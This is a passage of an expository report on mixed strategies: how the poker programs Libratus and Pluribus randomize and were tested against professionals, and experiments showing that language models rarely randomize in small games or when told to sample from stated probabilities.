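Poker programmers have often found that a program wins more when it randomizes less, even though more randomness has seemed safer so far in this report.

One method, thresholding, sets action probabilities below some cutoff to zero and scales up the rest. Purification, the extreme case, always plays the most probable action. Brown and Sandholm give two reasons why such changes can help. First, CFR is stopped before it finishes converging, so it leaves a little probability on actions it would eventually drop. Second, the program has solved a simplified game, whose exact probabilities may not suit the real one. They cite a 2012 paper by Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh for evidence that actions with high probability in a simplified game tend to do better in the full game.

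Brown and Sandholm measured the effect by playing versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their program that had won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Margin against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint, with small probabilities cut in the last two rounds | 18 ± 21 |
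| Subgame solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
| Subgame solving as in the match | 63 ± 28 |

Cutting small probabilities turned a narrow loss into a narrow win, although the intervals for both results include zero. Subgame solving helped far more, and Libratus cut no probabilities when it used that method.

Baby Tartanian8 was also an easy opponent for this test, because it could not detect that Libratus had become more predictable. Brown and Sandholm warn that cutting low probabilities to zero makes a program more exploitable, and they had seen this happen to Claudico, their program from 2015. Their example is "limping", which means calling at the start of a hand instead of raising. Suppose a program limps with 6 percent of its bad hands and 4 percent of its good ones. If good and bad hands are equally common, an opponent who sees a limp knows only that the hand is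 bad with probability 60 percent. With a cutoff of 5 percent, the program never limps with a good hand, so every limp reveals a bad one.

Libratus therefore used a gentler rule, called range thresholding, in the first two rounds. It dropped an action only if the action's probability was below 4 percent with every hand the program could hold. In the limping example, a cutoff of 5 percent under this rule would change nothing, because the probability of limping with a bad hand is higher than that. A cutoff of 7 percent would remove limping altogether, which also reveals nothing about the hand.

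### A decision by Pluribus

Pluribus also starts from a blueprint and draws its actions from an average strategy in the first round. It computed the blueprint in eight days on a single 64-core server. Brown and Sandholm (2019) estimate that renting the server would have cost about $144. If an opponent's first-round raise is close to a size in the blueprint, Pluribus uses a partly random rule to treat it as a nearby size. From the second round on, it always calculates a new strategy during play.

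Libratus solved its subgames to the end of the hand. With six players that would usually take too long, so Pluribus often stops its calculation early, for example at the start of the next betting round. It then needs a value for each position where it stops. Assuming that everybody will follow the blueprint from there would repeat the problem from rock-paper-scissors, where Rock looks as good as any other move if the opponent's mix never changes.

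Pluribus instead lets each player in the calculation, including itself, choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint. Each of the other three multiplies the blueprint's probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 100 percent. If the blueprint folds 20 percent of the time, calls 60 percent and raises 20 percent, the version that favors folding folds 56 percent of the time, calls 33 percent and raises 11 percent. Players can also mix the four. Because simulated opponents can switch to a way of playing that exploits a lopsided strategy, the calculation favors a more balanced one.

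Pluribus must also avoid giving away its cards by the way it bets. A player can hold any of 1,326 two-card combinations, and Pluribus tracks the probability that an observer who had seen only the betting would assign to each. It starts with equal probabilities and updates them using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of new evidence. Before acting, it calculates how it would play every hand it could hold. It then picks an action at random, using the probabilities it calculated for its actual hand.

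Choosing actions at random can cause a problem when Pluribus recalculates its strategy partway through a betting round. Suppose Pluribus randomly chooses to bet, an opponent makes an unexpected raise, and Pluribus recalculates from the start of the round. The new strategy might give betting with this hand a probability of zero, and its probabilities for what to do after betting could then be nonsense. To prevent this, Pluribus fixes the probabilities it used for its actual hand at each decision it has already made in that round. The strategies for its other possible hands and for its opponents can still change.

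From the second round on, Pluribus draws its actions from the last iteration of its calculation, although it uses the average to update its beliefs about everyone's cards. According to Brown and Sandholm, the last iteration helps it avoid poor actions that still have a little probability in the average. In effect, this serves the same purpose as thresholding and carries a similar risk, because a last iteration can be very lopsided, as in the rock-paper-scissors example where regret matching set Paper to 100 percent. Brown and Sandholm accept that this could make Pluribus more exploitable in principle but, without giving any measurement, judge the last iteration too unpredictable for anyone to exploit in practice.

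There is some reason to believe them, because hidden cards can partly replace a random draw. The bettor in Basic Endgame, for example, should bluff with 3 of her 18 losing hands. She can bluff at random one time in six when she holds a losing hand, or she can choose three losing hands in advance and always bluff with those. Her opponent can't see her cards, so either way a third of her bets are bluffs as far as he can tell. Knowing which three she chose would not help him much unless his own cards made some of them less likely. A program with a fixed action for every hand can therefore be hard to read if it has divided the hands well among its actions.

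The two programs differ in several details of the final draw. Brown and Sandholm say that Libratus solved its subgames with CFR+ and give the number of iterations, but they do not specify whether the program drew its action from the last iteration's strategy or from the average strategy.

| | Libratus | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Early rounds | Average strategy from the blueprint | Average strategy from the blueprint, in the first round only |
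| Later rounds | Result of CFR+ | Last iteration |
| Small probabilities | Cut below 4 percent in the first two rounds, if the action is that rare with every hand | No cutoff described; the last iteration has a similar effect |
| Own bet sizes | Shifted at random by up to 8 percent in each hand | Chosen from a short list, with no random shift described |

### The matches against professionals

Libratus played its match in January 2017 against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, it won by 147 mbb/hand, or 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, the unit poker players more often use. With a big blind of $100, that is $14.70 per hand, or about $1.76 million in play money over the match. Treating the hands as independent, Brown and Sandholm estimated a 0.0002 probability of such a result from luck alone.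 Libratus also beat each of the four players individually.

The organizers reduced the effect of luck by dealing each set of cards twice. They put the professionals in pairs, and Libratus received the same cards against one member of a pair that the other member received against Libratus. When the players had bet all their chips before the last card, the organizers averaged the result over all the cards that could still come.

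The professionals had a good chance to find any simple pattern in how Libratus chose its actions. Every evening they received records of the day's hands, including the cards that Libratus had folded. They could study these with any software and outside help they liked, and they spent hours a day doing so. They also divided the work of testing different bet sizes.

Pluribus played in two formats in 2019. In one, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. In the other, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm report the results for Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, and Facebook AI added those for Linus Loeliger, who played too late to be included in the paper.

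| Format | Hands | Pluribus's margin (mbb/hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Elias, five copies of Pluribus | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Ferguson, five copies of Pluribus | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |
| Loeliger, five copies of Pluribus | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

These results are much less certain than the one for Libratus. In the first format, a player who only broke even in the long run would have had a 0.028 chance of doing as well as Pluribus, by a one-sided test for profit. A two-sided 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −1 to 97 mbb/hand. Elias and Ferguson together lost 32 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 15. Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker, came close to breaking even.

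Without a correction for luck, 10,000 hands would have been far too few. The correction, called AIVAT, uses the known probabilities with which Pluribus chooses its actions. Suppose Pluribus bets or checks with equal probability, and estimates that betting is worth 60 chips and checking 20, for an average of 40. AIVAT subtracts 20 chips from the result of the hand if Pluribus randomly selects the bet, and adds 20 if it selects the check. These corrections cancel out over many hands, so they remove the luck in that random choice without favoring any player. AIVAT does something similar for the luck of the deal. Brown and Sandholm say that it reduced the variance by about a factor of nine. They could not correct for the professionals' choices in this way, because people do not supply the probabilities behind their decisions.

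The professionals singled out the mixing. Elias told Facebook AI that Pluribus's "major strength is its ability to use mixed strategies". He said people try to do the same, but most can't do it perfectly randomly and consistently. Ferguson found it "really hard to pin him down on any kind of hand". Michael Gagliano was struck more by its bet sizes, some of which he said people don't use.

These are expert opinions, and Elias and Ferguson had each played 5,000 hands against the program, but they couldn't see its probabilities. A player may find an opponent hard to read because of good random draws, well-chosen probabilities, or just unfamiliar bets. The match results can't separate these causes either, because a win rate reflects the combined effect of everything a program does well.

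### An opponent who knows the probabilities

A program can beat strong players and still have serious weaknesses they failed to find. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) looked for such weaknesses by giving an attacking program full access to its opponent's mixed strategy.

Their method, local best response, begins by treating every hand the opponent could hold as equally likely. After each of the opponent's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the opponent would take that action with it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if strong and weak hands are equally likely and the opponent bets 90 percent of the strong ones and 30 percent of the weak ones, an opponent who bets has a 75 percent chance of holding a strong hand.

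The attacker then estimates what each of its own actions would earn, looking only one action ahead and assuming that nobody bets after that. Suppose the pot is 100 dollars and the opponent would fold 60 percent of his possible hands to a 100-dollar bet. Even with a worthless hand, the attacker earns an average of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 dollars by betting. A perfect attacker would do at least as well, so this attacker's winnings are a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability.

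Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including those that came second and third in 2016. All four used mixed strategies that CFR had computed for a simplified game. The attacker beat each one by more than 3,180 mbb/hand. A player who folded every hand would lose only 750 mbb/hand, giving up a full big blind in half the hands and half a big blind in the others. The top three programs in the competition had finished less than 24 mbb/hand apart.

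In the test, the programs lost because their probabilities were wrong, so their bets revealed too much about their cards or they folded too often. They drew their actions properly, but even perfectly random draws don't protect against these errors. The attacker saw each action only after it happened and never had to predict a draw.

Most of the programs' losses came from grouping hands together. Even when the attacker could bet only the size of the pot or all its chips, which the programs' strategies nearly always covered, it won between about 2,600 and 4,000 mbb/hand. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that kept every hand separate but covered very few bet sizes. A full best response using only those sizes would have won 90 mbb/hand against it, but the attacker won 2,403 when it could choose from 56 sizes.

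When it was limited to the prepared bet sizes, however, the simple attacker lost 536 mbb/hand to the same program, although a better attacker could have won 90 mbb/hand. A program that does well against local best response may therefore still be exploitable. Lisý and Bowling did not test Baby Tartanian8, but they expected it to be highly exploitable because it used purification to save disk space.

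Calculating during play addresses both weaknesses. In its subgames, Libratus keeps every hand separate and responds to the exact bet. Brown and Sandholm tested the response to exact bets in a small poker game where one player could make a bet that the other had not prepared for. A program that rounded the bet to a familiar size had an exploitability of 1,465 mbb/hand. Safe nested subgame solving, which calculates a response to the exact bet, reduced exploitability to 119 mbb/hand.

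That is a large improvement, but it comes from a game small enough for an exact calculation, so it does not give a figure for Libratus in the full game. Lisý and Bowling tested neither Libratus nor Pluribus. Libratus still rounded many bets in the first two rounds, and Pluribus still groups hands when it looks ahead to later rounds. Lisý and Bowling say their method would work on programs that calculate during play if they can provide their strategy for all their possible hands within minutes.

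### What Pluribus lacks with six players

An equilibrium strategy is safe in two-player poker but not in six-player poker, where players can fail by following different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Any of infinitely many even spacings is an equilibrium, so players who each work one out independently will probably end up unevenly spaced.

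Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong human players rather than find an equilibrium. Pluribus's calculations during play also lack a guarantee, even with two players, because they assume opponents have been following the strategy Pluribus computed for them. To reduce the risk from this assumption being wrong, Pluribus starts each calculation from the beginning of the betting round, which allows the simulated opponents to act differently earlier in the round.

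The match didn't test Pluribus against players working together, either. Its opponents agreed not to collude, as the rules of poker require, and competed with each other for the prize money, whereas the professionals who faced Libratus planned their attacks as a team. Two or more players who coordinated might be able to exploit Pluribus in ways that no single opponent could.

### What an observer could predict

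Carnegie Mellon University's press release *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) states that "Pluribus also seeks to be unpredictable." This is true of the design in a limited sense. The programmers wrote in the random draw and, for Libratus, the random changes in bet size, while the probabilities came from self-play. The press release explains the claim by describing how Pluribus balances its play across all the hands it might hold, which mainly keeps opponents from working out its cards rather than from guessing its next action.

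Someone who knew the complete policy, but not the cards or random numbers, could often guess the next action. Brown and Sandholm mention that with most hands in six-player poker, Pluribus always folds at its first turn. An observer who always predicted a fold there would usually be right but would gain little, because folding those hands is correct whether or not anyone expects it.

After each action, the observer could also calculate the exact probability of every hand the program might hold, as local best response does. With enough computing power, he could then look for a best response. Neither program has a measured limit on how much he would win. Libratus's subgame solving gives some reason to expect that it would lose much less than the thousands of mbb/hand that earlier programs lost. For Pluribus, the evidence is mainly its match record.

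An opponent could not tell which of the possible hands Libratus held, or which action it would randomly choose when two or more had substantial probabilities. He also could not know in advance how far Libratus would shift its bet sizes in a new hand, although one bet might be enough to reveal the shift, since it stayed the same for the rest of the hand.

If he could also see the program's cards, he would know the probability of each action for that hand. If nearly all the probability was on one action, as it can be in a last iteration, he could predict the action almost certainly. Otherwise he would have to wait for the program to choose at random, unless he also had its random numbers.

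## How language models choose a strategy in small games

A poker program learns its probabilities by playing against itself. A language model has only a written description of the game, and it either works out a strategy in words or answers immediately. In small games with a known equilibrium, researchers can directly compare what a model chooses with what it should choose.

### Foster's experiment

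Foster used the game with one large prize, in which Row's prize for Top-Left is k times the base prize. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k.

The study tested six models. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash are commercial models that run on their makers' servers. The commercial models are lighter than their makers' largest, so the results may not carry over to the strongest systems.

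The prompt describes a one-time decision in which the model and "another participant" choose at the same time. It lists what each player earns in every outcome and labels the actions with neutral letters such as J and F. It doesn't mention equilibrium or randomizing, or instruct the model to earn as much as possible.

Foster set k to 2, 4 and 8, had each model play both roles, and used base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. Each of the resulting 18 decisions came in 12 versions, which combined three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and both orders of listing the actions in the prompt. If a model preferred the letter J or the action listed first, its choices would differ between versions, but the overall average would not shift.

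Every decision began in a new conversation, so the models had no memory of earlier choices. The open-weight models gave 40 valid replies to each version and the commercial ones gave 10. All six models played with reasoning on, writing out their thinking before choosing. The open-weight models also played with reasoning off, answering with a single letter.

A language model draws each word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities, and Foster's main setting of 1 leaves them unchanged. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and a model could in principle play a mixed strategy without deliberate randomization.

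### The pull of the large prize

The table shows the choices made with reasoning on and no random number generator available. The data for people come from Goeree and Holt, who tested the game with k set to 2 and 8.

| Percentage of choices | Equilibrium | People | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.8 | Nemotron | Haiku | Luna | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top, k = 2 | 50 | 48 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 50.1 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 48.9 |
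| Row plays Top, k = 4 | 50 | – | 99.8 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 63.9 |
| Row plays Top, k = 8 | 50 | 96 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 96.9 | 95.0 | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| Column plays Left, k = 2 | 50 | 48 | 50.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 49.7 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Column plays Left, k = 4 | 25 | – | 16.2 | 2.3 | 47.4 | 19.4 | 33.6 | 0.0 |
| Column plays Left, k = 8 | 12.5 | 16 | 14.7 | 1.6 | 46.9 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 0.0 |

When k was 8, every model playing as Row chose Top in at least 95 percent of its replies, almost exactly as people did. As Column, most models chose Left less often when k rose from 2 to 4, as they should in equilibrium. The equilibrium share of Left halves again between 4 and 8, but for five of the six models the share changed by less than three percentage points. Haiku came closest to the equilibrium shares as Column, though the difference was still statistically significant.

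Goeree and Holt's subjects were 50 economics students, 25 in each role, who played each game once for real money. The ordinary prizes were 40 and 80 cents, and the large one was $3.20. In a third version, the prize for Top-Left was cut to 44 cents. Only 8 percent of the Row players then chose Top, although the equilibrium prediction was still half. Goeree and Holt suggest that equilibrium may predict the even split in the symmetric game only by coincidence, because mistakes in either direction cost the same. They also note that the large prize still attracts players when people play such games repeatedly.

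Those students were not necessarily wrong to choose Top. Since 16 percent of the 25 Column players chose Left, Top earned an average of about 85 cents and Bottom about 74. If one more Column player had chosen Right, Bottom would have earned slightly more than Top. At k = 8, Top was also the better reply to four of the six models' own play as Column, the exceptions being Qwen3.8 and Gemini, which almost never chose Left.

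Reasoning made two of the three open-weight models more likely to choose Top. With k at 8 and reasoning off, Qwen3.8 chose Top in 65 percent of its replies and Nemotron in 55 percent. With reasoning on, both chose it in over 96 percent. Gemma 4 chose Top in 97 percent of replies even without reasoning.

No model received any money, which weakens the comparison with people. Raising the base prize tenfold never changed a model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points, but the prize was hypothetical. Foster cites earlier research on lotteries in which people became more cautious as real stakes rose but did not react to larger hypothetical ones.

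### An even split without mixing

With k at 2, the models playing as Row nearly always took the action that the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen3.8 in 1,432. The commercial models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. Each model's choices still split almost exactly in half between the two actions, which looks like equilibrium play.

Six versions of the prompt listed Top first, and the other six listed Bottom first. A model that always takes the first action listed therefore always plays Top in six versions and never in the rest, which averages to 50 percent. But an opponent who knew the wording of the prompt could predict nearly every choice.

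At this value of k, the payoffs give a player no reason to prefer either action, a point that often appeared in the models' replies. With the base prize at $100, over 96 percent of the Row replies from Qwen3.8 and Nemotron contained some form of the word "arbitrary". Even when a choice is arbitrary, a player who makes it the same way every time becomes predictable.

Some models favored the first-listed option less when they played as Column. At the $100 prize, Gemini chose Left in 63 percent of replies when Left was listed first and 47 percent when it was listed second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is one of the few cases in which a model's answers to a single prompt resembled an even mix.

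The students' 48 percent doesn't prove that any of them randomized either, since each made only one choice in that game. But a player who meets a random student can't tell which kind she has met, whereas one model can give nearly identical answers to the same prompt. Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies to each of 65 Row prompts, out of 72 different ones with k at 4 or 8 across the three base prizes.

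Raising the temperature makes the answers to each prompt more varied, but it doesn't direct them toward the equilibrium mix. When Foster raised it for the open-weight models with reasoning off, their choices moved toward an even split whether or not that was the equilibrium. Gemma 4, playing Column with k at 8, went from choosing Left 28 percent of the time to 32 percent, further from the correct 12.5 percent.

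### From the right mix to a single action

The models had learned the theory. Foster ran a keyword search on the replies at the $100 prize and found "equilibrium", or a form of the word, in at least 98 percent of replies from every model except Luna. The figure for Luna was 22 percent, but the makers of the commercial models release only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit such terms.

Foster also read 68 replies, chosen at random from four of the models with k at 4 and 8. All 12 replies from Qwen3.8 and all 16 from Gemma 4 gave the correct equilibrium. Haiku played Column in all 20 of its replies. Most of these also gave the correct equilibrium, but two put Column's probability of Left at one half and one left the calculation unfinished. All 48 of these replies then justified a single action instead of randomizing.

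In many of the Column replies, the model chose Right because it has the larger weight in the equilibrium mix. When k is 8, Column plays Right with probability 7/8 and Left with probability 1/8. These weights keep Row indifferent between its actions, and Column earns the same from Left and Right in equilibrium. If Column always plays Right, Row can always play Bottom, and Column then earns 1 instead of 1.5.

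Other Column replies chose Left to increase the two players' combined earnings. In Gemma 4's version, Column gets $100 either way, because Row will answer Left with Top and Right with Bottom, but Row gets $800 in the first case and only $200 in the second, so Left is better for the pair. This assumes Row can see Column's move before choosing, which the rules don't allow. Preferring higher combined earnings doesn't conflict with the prompt, which never told the model to care only about its own money, but a player who values the other's earnings is playing a game with different payoffs.

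As Row, Qwen3.8 usually treated Column's two actions as equally likely. It also compared each action's maximum regret, the most Row could lose by choosing it instead of the other action. With k at 8 and a $100 base prize, that is $100 for Top and $700 for Bottom. In three of its six replies as Row, Gemma 4 judged that Column would play Left with probability above 1/k. In the other three, it noted that Top and Bottom have the same worst result but Top has a better best result.

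One Gemma 4 reply came very close to the right answer. Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. The instruction to name a single letter rules out answering with probabilities, but a player can still choose the letter at random.

A model that argues for one action in each reply can still produce something like a mix if its arguments vary between replies. As Column, Haiku sometimes favored combined earnings and sometimes the larger weight. With k at 8, it chose Left 17 percent of the time, not far from the equilibrium share of 12.5 percent. An opponent who couldn't tell which argument would come next would face real uncertainty. But Haiku was hardly tracking the equilibrium, since with k at 4 it had chosen Left 19 percent of the time, when the equilibrium share was 25 percent.

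These readings come from a small sample, and Foster defined the categories after seeing the replies. Memorization may also explain part of the similarity to human play. Gemini named Goeree or Holt in 42 percent of its Row replies when k was 4 and the prize was $100, and in 27 percent when k was 8, so its training data evidently included the experiment.

### Thinking a limited number of steps ahead

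Level-k reasoning, a theory from economics, accounts for much of this pattern. (The k in its name is unrelated to the prize.) A level-0 player doesn't think about the game and takes each action with equal probability. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 opponent, and so on.

When the prize is 8, a level-1 Row player expects Column to play Left half the time. She plays Top because it earns her an average of (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5, while Bottom earns only 1.5. A level-1 Column player expects 1.5 from either action, so he has no preference. A level-2 Column player expects Row to play Top for the large prize, so he plays Right, which earns him 2 instead of the 1 he would get from Left.

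Foster found that Gemini's replies fit level 1 as Row and level 2 as Column. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would try to win the prize, so it always chose Right. The two predictions contradict each other. If Gemini played against itself with the prize at 8, the game would nearly always end in Top-Right, where Row earns 1 instead of its equilibrium average of 1.875.

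Another step of reasoning would not fix this. A Row player who expects Right should play Bottom, as Gemini did in two of its ten Row replies in Foster's sample. But the best responses in this game form a cycle, so wherever a player stops reasoning, an opponent who thinks one step further can beat her. She can remove that advantage only by playing the equilibrium mix.

### The same kind of game in other words

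Older models also chose a single action in games that call for a mixed strategy, and the wording of the game affected which action they chose. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) gave five models a zero-sum version of matching pennies with unequal stakes. The model wins if the coins match and loses if they don't. The stake is $1.50 when it chooses heads and $1.00 when it chooses tails.

If the model plays heads with probability p, it earns an average of 1.5p − (1 − p) dollars against an opponent who plays heads, and the negative of that amount against one who plays tails. Both averages are zero when p is 40 percent, so that is the mix no opponent can beat. Yang and Zhang then changed the payoffs so that the correct probability was sometimes above one half and sometimes below.

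The models could reportedly derive the correct strategy but failed to carry it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 almost never played an action when its correct probability was below one half, and almost always played it when the probability was above one half. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 also played actions with the wrong frequencies, but in less regular patterns.

The switch resembles the replies in Foster's experiment in which Column chose Right because it had the higher probability. Row's two actions each have probability one half, which may be why her choice depended instead on the size of the prize or the order of the list.

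In Yang and Zhang's second game, a startup and a large competitor each choose between a luxury product and an affordable one. The startup earns nothing if both choose the same product. Otherwise, it earns $10 million from the luxury product or $15 million from the affordable one. The competitor wants to drive the startup out of business.

If the competitor only wants to keep the startup's earnings down, the startup should choose luxury with probability 60 percent. It then averages $6 million whatever the competitor does, but would earn nothing if the competitor could predict its choice.

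The story made the models less likely to look for an equilibrium, and their choices became much harder to predict from the payoffs. In the one full reply that Yang and Zhang print, Gemini 2.5 Pro's argument was that the $15 million prize is tempting, so the competitor will expect the startup to choose the affordable product and will copy it, and the startup should therefore choose luxury. The reply stopped there and described the $10 million as highly probable. A competitor who followed the same argument would also choose luxury, and the startup would earn nothing.

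Yang and Zhang call the two games nearly identical, but the matching pennies prompt gives both players' winnings in dollars, while the business prompt leaves the model to infer the competitor's payoffs from a description of its aims. Some of the confusion could come from that missing information rather than from the story.

### A game that supplies the random choice

In all these experiments, a model that decided to randomize would have had to generate the random move itself. Lingyu Yang's *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) removed that difficulty by offering each model a random move on every turn, which it could play or ignore.

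The game comes from an old Chinese story about a horse race. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each of seven rounds, both players pick an unused horse at the same time, and the player with the faster horse earns a point. If the horses tie, the players split the point. The player with more points at the end wins.

Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium, which Yang checked by computer. This is because if one player picks at random, each of her opponent's horses is equally likely to meet any of hers, so the order in which he uses them makes no difference. On average, each player gets 3.5 of the 7 points.

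Yang tested five models from 2025. Each played ten tournaments in a row against every model, including itself, under each of three prompts. The first told the story and encouraged the model to win cleverly, the second gave only the rules, and the third stated that random selection is the equilibrium. Yang then measured how much better each model's choices fit a player who usually accepts the random suggestion than one who ignores it. With seven horses left, for example, accepting the suggestion multiplies the odds of the first kind of player over the second by 4.6, and rejecting it multiplies them by 0.4.

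The weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, ignored the suggestions under every prompt. Doubao kept playing its fastest horses early, even after losing. The stronger models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) accepted the suggestions much more often, but mainly when the prompt gave them the equilibrium and their opponent was also strong.

Against the weaker models, they stopped randomizing and exploited the patterns they saw. That makes sense against a predictable opponent, so a low score on Yang's measure is not always a failure. The measure would also miss a model that randomized in its own way.

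Under the prompt with the story, o4-mini first guessed that random play was the equilibrium, then suspected that the best strategy was more complicated. So giving the models a ready-made random move did not make them randomize, and even telling them to randomize worked for only some. However, ten tournaments per pair is a small sample, and all five models are much older than Foster's.

### A mechanism that suppresses equilibrium play

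Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, argue that an internal mechanism, not a lack of ability, keeps the models from playing equilibrium strategies. Most of their evidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the equilibrium involves no randomization. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect, and defecting earns more whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

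Four older open-weight models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves, answering with one word. Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round. The much smaller Llama-3-8B nearly always defected.

To see how Llama-3-8B reached its choice, the researchers used the logit lens, which estimates the answer a model would give if its processing stopped at an intermediate layer. The estimates favored defection through the first 24 of the 32 layers. The estimated probability of cooperating then rose to 95 percent near the end, before falling to 39 percent in the final output. The researchers could move this final probability anywhere from 0 to 92.5 percent by fixing the strength of a single internal signal at one layer. This is good evidence that the signal can control the choice in this model and this game.

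The evidence for the larger models is weaker. Llama-3-70B showed the same late rise but ended at 82 percent. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos say this final figure tracks how each model behaves when it reasons step by step. Their results table contradicts this, because Llama-3-70B settled on mutual defection when it reasoned that way.

The mechanism also depends on particular words. When the researchers renamed the actions Circle and Square and described the game neutrally, the larger models' cooperation rate fell from 100 percent to between 36 and 52 percent, and the late rise disappeared in Llama-3-8B.

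In ordinary matching pennies, the signal did not reliably control the choice. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the equilibrium is 50/50, but Llama-3-8B still drifted toward one action, while the larger models matched the frequencies by alternating between heads and tails. When the researchers set the temperature to zero, so that each model always gave its most probable answer, two copies of the same model alternated in perfect sync. With both Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, one copy won all 50 rounds, although each copy played heads exactly half the time.

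The researchers also generated 48 random games with neutral labels, 12 of which have only a mixed equilibrium. They measured how far the models' action frequencies were from the nearest equilibrium, on a scale from 0 to 2. In the main runs, at temperature 0.7, no model averaged within 0.1 of equilibrium in any of the 12 games. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-32B came within about 0.1 in three of them, although the paper states that no model came near. The mechanism cannot explain why the models failed to mix in these games, because the games contain no words about cooperation to trigger it.

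## How language models draw from probabilities they are given

A poker program draws from its mixed strategy by generating a random number and playing the action assigned to the range that contains it. A language model without tools can't call a random number generator, so any randomness must come from how it writes its answer. Researchers test this drawing step alone by giving a model the probabilities and asking for a single action, so the model doesn't have to work out a strategy.

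### Asking for 49 percent

Before the game experiments described in the previous section, Yang and Zhang asked models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, sending each request 100 times in separate calls. When p was 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only 2 of the 100 calls. At 49 percent, models almost never answered "1", and just above 50 percent they almost always did. For all eight models tested, a graph of the share of "1" answers against p was a step instead of the straight diagonal line that correct sampling would produce.

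When the stated probability was exactly 50 percent, the models favored particular words. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" in 98 percent of its answers. Yet when "sun" came first in the prompt and its stated probability dropped to 49 percent, Gemini never chose it. The same happened with all 11 pairs of words, so a change of one percentage point in the prompt was enough to override even a strong preference.

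"Always give the most likely answer" describes the models well only when they have two options. In one version with three options, "0" should have come up 50 percent of the time, "1" 40 percent and "2" 10 percent, but the share of "0" ranged from none of the answers to all of them, depending on the model.

The failure also appeared in a practical genetics task that Yang and Zhang gave to five models. A fragment of genetic code matched genes A and B equally well, while 1,000 earlier fragments had matched only A and 1,500 had matched only B. To preserve that ratio, the models should have assigned ambiguous fragments to A 40 percent of the time. All five calculated the 40 percent but then nearly always chose B. Out of 500 such fragments, B would get nearly all of them instead of 300.

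### Nine probabilities, with and without reasoning

Foster ran a similar test on the six newer models from his game experiment, using nine probabilities between 1 and 99 percent. The prompt named one of two letters and gave the probability of choosing it, with no opponent or prize. The open-weight models answered 480 times at each probability with reasoning off and 480 times with it on.

| Stated probability of the named letter | Qwen3.8, immediate | Qwen3.8, reasoning | Gemma 4, immediate | Gemma 4, reasoning | Nemotron, immediate | Nemotron, reasoning |
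|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65% | 2% |
| 25% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 69% | 2% |
| 33% | 31% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71% | 4% |
| 50% | 66% | 77% | 75% | 70% | 81% | 90% |
| 67% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% | 99% |
| 75% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| 90% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% | 100% |

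Gemma 4 always chose the more likely letter, whether or not it reasoned first. Nemotron's immediate answers depended mostly on which letter the prompt named, so it gave that letter more than half the time even when the instruction asked for 1 percent. Qwen3.8 came closest to mixing. Without reasoning, its rate was within five points of the requested one at 10, 25, 33, 90 and 99 percent, but it missed by 14 points or more at 1, 50, 67 and 75 percent.

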